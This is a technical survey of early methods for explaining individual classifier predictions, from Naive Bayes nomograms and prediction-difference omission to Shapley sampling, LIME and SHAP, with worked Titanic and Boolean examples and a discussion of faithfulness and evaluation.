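# Explaining individual classifier predictions: the early attribution methods and how they were evaluated

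## What it means to explain one prediction

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that represents how much it contributed to that output. Methods that can do this for any kind of classifier date from about 2008. Part of the demand came from medicine, where practitioners were reluctant to use models whose predictions came without explanations, even though these models often performed better than the alternatives.

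A classifier is a function f that takes a description of one case and returns a probability for each class. The case is called an *instance*, such as a patient record, an image or a document, and its components are *features*, such as an age, a pixel or a word. With n features, an instance is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and f_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c. (Some classifiers return only a label or a score, and the definition can be extended to them.) An *attribution* for class c at x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. In most methods, a positive number means that the feature raised f_c(x), a negative number means that the feature lowered it, and the size shows by how much. The person who wants the explanation chooses c, which is usually the predicted class but can be another class.

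Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, begin with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Their model predicts whether a passenger survived from sex, ticket class and age group. With no information about a passenger, the predicted chance of survival is 32%. For this passenger, an adult woman travelling third class who did survive, it is 67%. The attribution explains the increase by showing how each feature affected the prediction. Only being female raised it, and this outweighed the other two effects. Her third-class ticket lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

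The model here is Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class. That assumption makes the attribution easy to read off, because a logarithm turns the model's equation into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{survived}\mid x)}{P(\text{died}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{survived})}{P(\text{died})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{survived})}{P(x_i\mid \text{died})}$$

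Each term in the sum on the right belongs to exactly one feature. On this scale 32% is about −0.75 and 67% is about 0.71, so the terms for sex, class and age must add up to roughly 1.46. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every additive attribution needs a reference to compare the prediction against, whether or not its users state one. For the Titanic passenger, the reference is the 32%.

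Few models have a separate term for each input. A neural network mixes its inputs at every layer, so no term in its equation depends on sex alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to produce the same kind of list for any classifier, using only its inputs and outputs, and they tried their method on a neural network trained on the same passenger data. The network gave the woman a lower chance of survival, and the third-class ticket counted far more heavily against her in its attribution. The two explanations don't contradict each other, because each describes a different model.

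### One instance or the whole data set

Earlier methods for finding which features matter to a classifier mostly did so for all instances at once. Feature selection, for example, picks the inputs a model needs to predict well over a whole data set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, call this an "ensemble view" and give cases where it misleads. One of their classifiers separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, *Iris setosa*, which has smaller petals, and *Iris virginica*, which has larger ones. Larger petals would make a *setosa* flower more like *versicolor* but a *virginica* flower less like it, so averaging over all the flowers would tend to cancel out the effect of petal size.

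In their chemical example, they trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. One of these, the epoxide group, generally makes molecules mutagenic. The attribution to that feature was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained it, but slightly negative for almost all the steroids that did. Chemists had discussed the immunity of steroids to this effect as early as 1983. A model-wide ranking would put epoxides among the dangerous groups, which is true of the compounds as a whole but doesn't help someone working on a steroid.

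The literature calls explanations of single instances *local* and explanations of the whole model *global*. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that one global measure, SAGE, is the average of a local one over the data. Averaging hides the instances whose explanations differ from the overall pattern.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko distinguished two levels of explanation. A *model-level* explanation describes how a particular model arrives at its output, such as why it predicted that a passenger would survive. A *domain-level* explanation describes how the features and the outcome are related in reality, such as why the passenger did survive. A method that can only query the model works at the model level, and its findings apply to the domain only to the extent that the model has learned the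 domain correctly.

So an explanation can be right about a model that is wrong. Štrumbelj and Kononenko constructed such cases. They let a neural network overfit a data set whose features had nothing to do with the labels. Its accuracy was 0.5, the same as guessing, but it had learned patterns from the noise, and a correct explanation has to show those patterns. In another data set, three features fully determined the class, but through a parity rule that logistic regression cannot represent. The logistic regression model learned nothing, and the attributions for its predictions were close to zero. Those attributions are correct for the model, though they would be badly wrong as a description of the data.

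*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a later, better-known case. A classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A developer needs to see an explanation that highlights the snow, because it shows what the classifier relies on, even though snow is not a feature of wolves.

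The distinction also affects which attribution method to choose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of one method that differ in how they treat features whose values count as unknown. One version breaks the statistical dependence between known and unknown features, and the other preserves it. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. The version that breaks the dependence gave body mass index an attribution of zero, as expected for a feature the model never received. The version that preserves it gave body mass index a nonzero attribution, because body mass index correlates with features the model did use.

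Chen and colleagues do not regard either answer as a mistake. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned her down is asking about that particular model. When the researchers set applicants' highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another, the predicted risk of default fell much further with rankings from the version that breaks the ties. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action has little interest in any particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the drug response, the version that preserves the ties recovered more of the 40. Even the applicant's explanation concerns only the bank's score, and changing a feature to improve that score would not necessarily make her more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey identify confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

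### Faithful and plausible

An explanation at the model level can look right and still be wrong, which makes the failure hard to notice. The usual terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Either property can occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible ones, but they may have nothing to do with the model's computation. The snow in the wolf photographs is a faithful but implausible explanation for the prediction "wolf".

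Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual basis. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model processed the text.

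The distinction has legal force in US consumer credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the notices that creditors must send when they refuse a loan. A notice must list the principal reasons for the refusal, and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Congress intended the notices partly as a check on discrimination, which requires them to be faithful, because otherwise a notice could list an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic decided the case.

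Jacovi and Goldberg, who popularised the definition of faithfulness, soon called it "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Their test case is a text classifier that works in two stages: a selector picks out some words, and a predictor then sees only those words. The selected words look like a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could choose the class itself and signal it through the positions of the words, taking them from the start of the text for one class and from the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on the positions alone. For one such classifier of film reviews, the network recovered the decision 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This shows that the design does nothing to stop the predictor from exploiting the positions,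 but does not prove that the predictor did so.

The explanation lacks a statement of what it is supposed to mean. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about attributions. One reader may take a list of numbers as a forecast of how the output would move if each feature changed, another may take it as a ranking, and a third may look only at the top few entries. The list can be accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than wait for a method that is strictly faithful everywhere.

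### Why explanations are hard to check

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its predictions with known labels, but they have no known correct attributions to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot supply them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Judges who do not understand the model will grade how plausible the explanation seems, and will tend to mark down explanations that expose a fault, such as the one that points to snow.

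A computer can log every multiplication in a neural network, but the log doesn't explain a prediction in terms of features. Attribution methods were developed to turn that computation into one number per feature, and nobody has a record of the correct numbers to check them against. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, still treat this missing ground truth as the central obstacle, and compare the situation to judging a clustering algorithm without knowing the true groups. They cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. Artificial data solve only part of the problem, because the designer decides which features determine the label in the data, but a model trained on the data may have learned something else.

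The remaining option is to experiment by removing a feature and seeing whether the output changes. Many attribution methods work this way, and so do many of the tests of them. Most models, however, cannot run with a feature missing. Naive Bayes can, because the sum above still yields a probability without the term for sex. A neural network that receives the passenger's sex as 0 for male and 1 for female still needs a number for that input. Entering 0 would describe the woman as a man, and entering the average over all passengers would give her a value that no one on the ship had. One could run the network with both values and average the two outputs, but then one has to choose the weights. They could be equal, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, or they could match the proportions of the sexes among everyone on board or among the adults in third class.

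The value that stands in for a missing feature is the *replacement value*, and researchers have tried many. Covert and colleagues analysed 26 explanation methods that rely on removal. Some set the missing features to zero, or to grey in an image. Others blur the region, fill it with the output of a generative model, or average over values drawn from the data. None of these is the same as the feature being absent. Blurring, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. A few methods avoid replacement by training a separate model for each subset of features, but the predictions with features missing then come from models other than the one being explained.

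Attribution scores depend on what replaces a removed feature. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want authors to report the reference along with the result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that replacement can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A change in the output may then be due more to the unusual input than to the missing feature. A researcher who removes features both to compute an attribution and to test it faces this problem twice, and if both steps use the same replacement value, the test cannot show that the value was a poor choice.

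## Removing one feature at a time, up to 2008

Some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, have a separate term for each feature, so a feature can be removed without choosing a replacement value. Researchers could explain the predictions of these classifiers early on. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko extended feature removal to classifiers without separate terms by estimating what the prediction would have been without each feature in turn.

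### Contributions read directly from the model

In naive Bayes, the probability of a class is a product divided by a normalising sum, which Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, write as

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(c)\prod_i P(x_i\mid c)}{\sum_k P(c_k)\prod_i P(x_i\mid c_k)}$$

Every feature appears in the denominator, so the probability cannot be split into one part per feature. The probabilities of survival and death have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns the remaining product into the sum used for the Titanic passenger in the previous section. Each term in that sum compares the odds of survival among people with a given value of one feature to the odds among everyone on board.

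Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, drew these terms as a nomogram, a chart of ruled lines that lets a reader do a calculation without a computer. Of the 2,201 people in their Titanic data, 711 survived, so the overall odds of survival were 711 to 1,490, or 0.48. The odds for women were 344 to 126, or 2.73, so the term for being a woman is the natural logarithm of 2.73/0.48, which is 1.744. The same calculation gives −0.347 for a third-class ticket and −0.048 for being an adult. The log odds for a person with no known features are −0.740. Adding the three terms gives 0.609 for an adult woman in third class, or a 65% chance of survival, close to the 67% from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's model. A feature with an unknown value scores zero points on the chart, which is equivalent to removing it in naive Bayes.

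Nomograms for logistic regression are older, and physicians use them for prognosis in cancer. They usually put zero at the lowest-scoring value of each feature. Redrawing the line for sex this way moves being male from −0.573 to 0 and being female from 1.744 to 2.317. The predictions stay the same, but being male no longer appears to count against a passenger. Možina and colleagues preferred to put zero at the average for everyone on board, so that the chart shows evidence both for and against survival. The *Nomogram* component of Orange, a data-analysis program, still draws such charts for both kinds of classifier.

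In 2006, the ExplainD framework applied the same reasoning to additive classifiers in general, with implementations for naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with a weighted sum of the features). All of these explanations are faithful by construction, because they show the numbers that the model adds up.

### Omitting a finding from a belief network

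Belief networks, or Bayesian networks, allow features to interact. Each is a graph of variables, with conditional probabilities attached to its arrows that together define the probability of every combination of values. A user enters the known values, called findings, and a program computes the probabilities of the unknown ones, such as a diagnosis. The effect of one finding can depend on the others, so there is no separate term for each finding. But the user can still leave a finding out, and the program will compute the probability of the diagnosis from the rest.

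Henri Suermondt used this in INSITE, a program he described in 1992 for explaining the conclusions of belief networks. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, report that he compared several ways of measuring the effect of findings and settled on cross-entropy. The cost of omitting a finding f from the evidence e is then

$$\sum_j P(d_j\mid e)\,\log\frac{P(d_j\mid e)}{P(d_j\mid e\setminus f)}$$

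where the d_j are the possible values of the diagnosis and e∖f is the evidence without f. The cost is zero when the omission changes nothing, and it is never negative, so it gives the size of an effect without its direction. INSITE reported separately which findings supported the conclusion and which conflicted with it.

Omission has an exact meaning here because the network models the findings as well as the diagnosis. Leaving out a finding F amounts to averaging over the values it could have had:

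$$P(d\mid e\setminus f)=\sum_v P(F=v\mid e\setminus f)\;P(d\mid e\setminus f,\,F=v)$$

The weights depend on the patient's other findings. If those findings make low blood pressure likely, low blood pressure gets a large weight in the average. An ordinary classifier doesn't provide these weights, because it models only the class.

Lacave and Díez say the method's main shortcoming is that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster algorithms partly addressed this problem. For example, Jensen's (1995) "cautious propagation" quickly computes the effect of retracting a single finding or changing its value.

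*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) tested INSITE on six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. Each worked through ten cases from surgery, first unaided and then with a belief network called ALARM, adding INSITE's explanations for half of the cases. The share of wrong diagnoses on a participant's list grew in 6 of 65 readings of a case with ALARM alone, and in none with explanations. However, the study used only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, so doing better meant agreeing with the program. The explanations also combined omission costs with chains of reasoning through the network, and the study did not separate the effects of the two.

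Other systems measured the effect of each finding as it was added. David Madigan and colleagues proposed a display of this kind in 1996, and Lacave and Díez point out that the importance it gives a finding depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. Omitting one finding at a time from the full set avoids this, because it compares every finding against the same complete evidence.

### The prediction difference

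In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko applied omission to any classifier that returns probabilities. The contribution of feature i to a prediction is

$$f(x)-f(x\setminus A_i)$$

where A_i is the feature and f(x∖A_i) is the prediction when its value is unknown.

They proposed three scales for the difference. The simplest subtracts one probability from the other. The *information difference* subtracts their base-2 logarithms, giving a result in bits. It resembles a measure that Kononenko had used for naive Bayes in the early 1990s, log₂ P(c|aᵢ) − log₂ P(c), but the older measure adds one feature to a prediction made with none, while the newer one removes one feature from a prediction made with all of them. The third scale, *weight of evidence*, subtracts the logarithms of the odds. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and the diagnostic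 system PATHFINDER had already used it in 1991 to show how a finding favoured one disease over another. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues later built an explanation method around it in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021).

The choice of scale can change which feature looks most important. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.90. Without one feature the probability would be 0.80, and without another it would be 0.98.

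| Scale | Removal lowers 0.90 to 0.80 | Removal raises 0.90 to 0.98 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability difference | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Information difference (bits) | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Weight of evidence (bits) | 1.17 | −2.44 |

The supporting feature has the larger effect on the first two scales, but the opposing feature's effect is twice as large on the third. Odds are much more sensitive than probabilities when the probability is near 0 or 1. Weight of evidence also suits naive Bayes, where deleting a feature's term changes the log odds by exactly the amount shown on the nomogram.

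Most other classifiers need some way to simulate the missing value. Some learning algorithms accept a special code for "unknown", but they handle it in different ways, and the explanation would then depend partly on that handling. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead put each possible value of the feature into the instance, one after another, and average the predictions. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, gives the formula as

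$$p(y\mid x\setminus A_i)\approx\sum_s p(A_i=a_s)\;p(y\mid x\leftarrow A_i=a_s)$$

where y is the class, the arrow means that the value a_s replaces the actual one, and p(A_i = a_s) is the proportion of all instances with that value, known as its prior. For a numerical feature, the method divides the range into intervals, uses the midpoint of each as a replacement value, and weights it by the proportion of instances in the interval.

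The naive Bayes model built from Možina and colleagues' counts gives the woman in third class a 65% chance of survival and would give a man in her position 15%. Women made up 21% of the people on board, so the prediction without her sex is 0.21 × 65% + 0.79 × 15%, or about 26%. Being female therefore contributes 39 percentage points.

The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. It also takes little computation. Explaining an instance with ten features, each with five possible values, takes 41 predictions. To describe a whole model, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko combined the positive and negative contributions from many instances separately. This avoids some of the cancelling that hid the effect of petal size in the iris example. They tested the method on artificial data where they knew which features were important.

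In June 2008, Vincent Lemaire and two colleagues at a French telecommunications company presented work on a similar problem in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method* (Lemaire, Féraud and Voisine, 2008). Robnik-Šikonja describes their method, like his own, as a general one that changes a model's inputs and observes its outputs, and notes that they applied it to customer relationship management. The two groups had different users in mind, which is clearer from a later tool for naive Bayes that Lemaire describes in *KAWAB*. The tool tries all the possible values of each feature, one feature at a time, to find those that raise the probability of a chosen class, which suggests what a company might try to change. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko make similar substitutions but average the results to estimate what the actual value contributed.

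### A worked example and its failure

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko illustrate the method with four features, A₁ to A₄, that can each be 0 or 1. The class is 1 when A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, and 0 otherwise. A₄ has no effect. They assume a model that has learned this rule perfectly and explain its prediction for the instance (1, 0, 0, 1), which belongs to class 1.

Changing A₁ to 0 would change the class. Both values of A₁ are equally common, so the average prediction without it is 0.5. The same is true of A₂ and A₃, because changing either one makes the two unequal. Changing A₄ has no effect. On the weight-of-evidence scale, A₁, A₂ and A₃ each contribute 4.09 bits and A₄ contributes 0.

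The figure of 4.09 depends partly on the Laplace correction, which is used because a probability of 1 has infinite odds. The correction replaces p with (Np + 1)/(N + 2) for N training instances and two classes. With 16 instances, one for each combination of the four features, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18. The odds are then 17 to 1, and log₂ 17 is 4.09. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, with log odds of zero. With 1,000 training instances, the same rule and the same perfect model would give 9.97 bits.

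For the instance (0, 0, 1, 0), the method gives every feature a contribution of zero. The class is 0 for two separate reasons: A₁ is 0, and A₂ differs from A₃. Changing any one feature removes at most one of these reasons, and the other still keeps the class at 0. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

| Instance | Predicted class | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
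| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For four of the 16 possible instances, the method attributes zero to every feature. It therefore cannot distinguish A₁, which is enough by itself to settle the class, from A₄, which the model ignores. A search for better values would also find none, since no single change leads to class 1. Similarly, if a bank's model refuses an applicant for both low income and a past default, and either would have been enough, the method gives both a contribution of zero.

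Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, attribute the problem to interactions between features. They write that removing single features works if the model is additive but can mislead otherwise. However, interactions do not always make the method miss a feature. In an example from Robnik-Šikonja, the class depends on whether the number of ones among three features is odd or even, which is about the strongest interaction three features can have. Changing any one of them changes the class, so each receives a contribution of 0.5 on the probability scale. The method misses a feature when there is another reason that is enough to produce the same prediction.

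Even when this method finds every relevant feature, the contributions may not add up to anything meaningful. In the odd-or-even example they total 1.5, although the model's prediction of 1 is only 0.5 above its average over all instances. With the additive models described earlier, a reader can start from the overall odds and add the contributions to get the prediction, but that doesn't work here because each of the three features gets credit for an effect that needs all of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later method addressed both faults by removing features in combination.

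### Duplicated features and priors that ignore the other features

Data sets often record the same fact more than once, for example as both a date of birth and an age. Suppose the Titanic data had two identical columns for sex. A model could treat a passenger as female if either column had that value, and its predictions for real passengers would be the same as with one column. But hiding either column alone would not change the prediction for a woman, so both columns would receive a contribution of zero. Another model with the same predictions might use only the first column, and that column would then receive the entire contribution of sex.

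Naive Bayes has the opposite problem, because it counts both copies in full. A second column for sex would raise the log odds for the woman in third class by another 1.744 and her predicted chance of survival from 65% to 91%. The explanation would correctly show two large contributions, since the model does count her sex twice. Features that partly duplicate each other have a similar effect. When Možina and colleagues compared their chart with one for logistic regression, the only noticeable difference was the position of the crew. Most of the crew were men, so naive Bayes counts the low survival rate of men under sex and again, in part, under crew membership.

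How duplicates affect the prediction difference also depends on the weights in the average. A belief network would give no weight to "male" when the other column is "female", so omitting one of two identical findings never changes the prediction. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's priors ignore the other column, so they give "male" a weight of 79% in the hidden column even when the visible one is "female". No passenger could have both values, but including this combination shows whether the model uses the hidden column. Chen and colleagues later called this kind of explanation "true to the model".

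The drawback is that some of the averaged predictions are for instances that could not exist. In the Titanic data the error is sometimes small. Naive Bayes treats sex as related to ticket class and age through survival, and its probabilities imply that 18% of adults in third class are women, compared with 21% overall. Using 18% instead of 21% lowers the prediction without the woman's sex from 26% to 24%, which is exactly the result of deleting the term for sex from the sum.

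It can also be much larger. The crew were all adults, but they made up 40% of the people on board. To explain a prediction for a child, the method hides whether the child was a passenger or a crew member, and gives a weight of 40% to the prediction for a child in the crew. Naive Bayes would compute this prediction from the separate terms for children and for crew. A neural network might return almost anything, because its training data contains no children in the crew.

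*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) aims to explain specific decisions without using any such combinations. These combinations also occur in measures of a feature's importance to a whole model, such as the one Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. His measure shuffles the values of one feature across the data set, leaves the other features in place, and records how much the accuracy changes. For example, shuffling status in the Titanic data would list many of the children as crew members.

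## Removing features in combination, 2009 to 2017

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the expression (1 OR 1) to argue against methods that remove one feature at a time, including the one Kononenko had helped design in 2008. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so these methods find both values irrelevant. If both are hidden, however, the result could be 0, so the new method removed features in every possible combination.

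### Dividing a prediction among its features

In a first version, from 2009, Štrumbelj and his colleagues retrained the classifier on each subset of the features and compared the predictions that the retrained models gave for the instance. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the method needed the training data and the learning algorithm as well as the classifier. The 2010 version keeps the original classifier and fills in the missing values. If only the features in a set S are known, the *prediction difference* is

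$$\Delta(S)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y\in A}\bigl[f_c(x_S,\,y_{\bar S})-f_c(y)\bigr]$$

where A contains every possible combination of feature values, x_S stands for the instance's own values for the features in S, and y_S̄ for the values that y supplies for the rest. Δ(S) is therefore the average prediction when S is known, minus the average prediction when nothing is known. All combinations count equally, however rare they are in the data.

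In the OR example, three of the four combinations give 1, so the average with nothing known is 3/4. Knowing either value raises it to 1, and so does knowing both. Δ is therefore 1/4 for each value alone and 1/4 for the two together. The separate contributions sum to 1/2, which is 1/4 more than the joint contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the difference of −1/4 as an interaction between the two values and divide it equally, so each value gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

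They proved that dividing every interaction equally among the features involved always gives the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\Delta(S\cup\{i\})-\Delta(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For (1 OR 1) there are two orders. Whichever value comes first raises the average from 3/4 to 1 and earns 1/4, and the other then adds nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 1/8.

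Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the proceeds satisfies four axioms. Applied to predictions, they are:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to Δ(N), the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every subset of the others receive the same attribution.
- *Dummy*: a feature that makes no difference to any subset receives zero.
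- *Additivity*: if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko based their case on the first three, but uniqueness depends on the fourth as well.

The method also fixes the failures described in the previous section. Under the rule that the class is 1 when A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, removing single features gave every feature in the instance (0, 0, 1, 0) a contribution of zero. The average probability of its class, 0, is 3/4, so the contributions must add up to the remaining 1/4. The Shapley values are 1/6 for A₁, 1/24 each for A₂ and A₃, and 0 for A₄. A₁ gets the most because its value alone determines the class, while A₂ and A₃ can determine it only together. In the odd-or-even example, each of the three features gets 1/6 instead of 1/2, and the total now equals the 0.5 by which the prediction exceeds the average.

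### Estimating the values by sampling

Computing the formula exactly means averaging over every combination of values for every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate each attribution from a random sample instead. For feature i of instance x, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random instance y.
3. Make two copies of y. In both, overwrite the features that come before i with their values from x. In the first copy only, overwrite i as well.
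4. Run the classifier on both copies and record the first prediction minus the second.

The attribution is the average of the recorded differences. Suppose we want to know how much being female contributed to the prediction for the woman in third class on the Titanic. The random order might be ticket class, sex, age, and the random instance might be a boy in first class. Both copies then take the woman's ticket class, which comes before sex in the order, and the boy's age, which comes after it. The recorded difference is between the classifier's predictions for a girl and a boy in third class. Another draw might give the difference between the predictions for a woman and a man who are both in the crew.

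The average converges on the exact Shapley value. Keeping the error below e takes Z²σ²/e² samples, where σ² is the variance of the differences and Z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the variance cannot exceed 1. In the worst case, 99% of the attributions will be within 0.01 of their true values after about 65,000 samples per feature, and each sample takes two predictions. The number of samples per feature does not grow with the number of features, although the algorithm has to repeat the sampling for each one.

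In practice the variance was smaller. The largest variance for any feature, across 23 data sets and eight kinds of classifier, was 0.44. On the artificial data, about a thousand samples per feature gave fairly small errors. Classifiers that had learned little needed the fewest samples, because their output hardly changed. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but a few combinations of classifier and data set took longer. On a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted model (a combination of many naive Bayes classifiers) took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that few people could make sense of an explanation with hundreds of entries anyway.

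### LIME: fitting a simple model around one instance

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the classifier near one instance with a simple model, whose weights serve as the attribution. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin accepted that a complex classifier may have no simple description overall, but expected a simple model to imitate it well enough locally.

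The method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* first divides the instance into parts that a person can recognise. In a document these are words, even if the classifier works with something less readable. In an image they are *superpixels*, contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then creates altered copies of the instance. For each copy it picks at random how many parts to keep, picks that many parts at random, and removes the others by deleting the words or turning the patches grey. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model g that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, by minimising

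$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original it keeps, and D is its distance from the original. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and the width σ (a different quantity from the σ in the sampling formula) determines how fast the weight decreases with distance.

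To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only K parts to have nonzero weights. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, then refits the weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

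One LIME explanation was for a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words in the explanation included "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

Explanations of this form cannot capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone is common to all of them. A linear model may also fit the classifier poorly, even close to the instance. Ribeiro and his colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user, which would at least reveal a poor fit.

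Unlike Shapley values, LIME's attributions need not add up to the prediction. Suppose LIME explains (1 OR 1) by setting removed values to 0, so that the four possible copies have outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The unaltered copy has a weight of 1, the copies with one value removed have 1/2 each, and the copy with both removed has 1/4. The best linear fit has a constant of 4/9 and attributes 1/3 to each value. The constant and the two attributions add up to 10/9, although the expression equals 1.

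### SHAP: choosing weights that return Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected LIME and the sampling algorithm above. They observed that both, like several methods for neural networks, explain a prediction with a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then proposed three properties that the attributions should have. *Local accuracy* requires the constant and the attributions to add up to the prediction. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the instance to receive zero. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall.

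Only Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME must lack at least one of them. Lundberg and Lee attributed this to its weights, which Ribeiro and his colleagues had chosen by judgement, and worked out which weights would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. They removed the limit on the number of features and gave a copy that keeps s of the n features the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

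With ten features, a copy that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps only one, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The weight therefore has little to do with how close a copy is to the original input. Copies with one feature present show what that feature does alone, and copies with one feature missing show what it adds to all the rest. At s = 0 and s = n the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match the model's output exactly both when every feature is missing and when none is. This guarantees local accuracy.

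For (1 OR 1), with removed values again set to 0, the regression with these weights gives a constant of 0 and attributes 1/2 to each value, for a total of exactly 1. The earlier answer of 1/8 was also a Shapley value, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over both possible values of a missing input instead of setting it to 0, so they started from 3/4. In the three-feature example, where the prediction for (0, 0, 1, 0) was 1/4 above average, the regression gives the same 1/6, 1/24 and 1/24 as the formula if it fills in missing values the same way.

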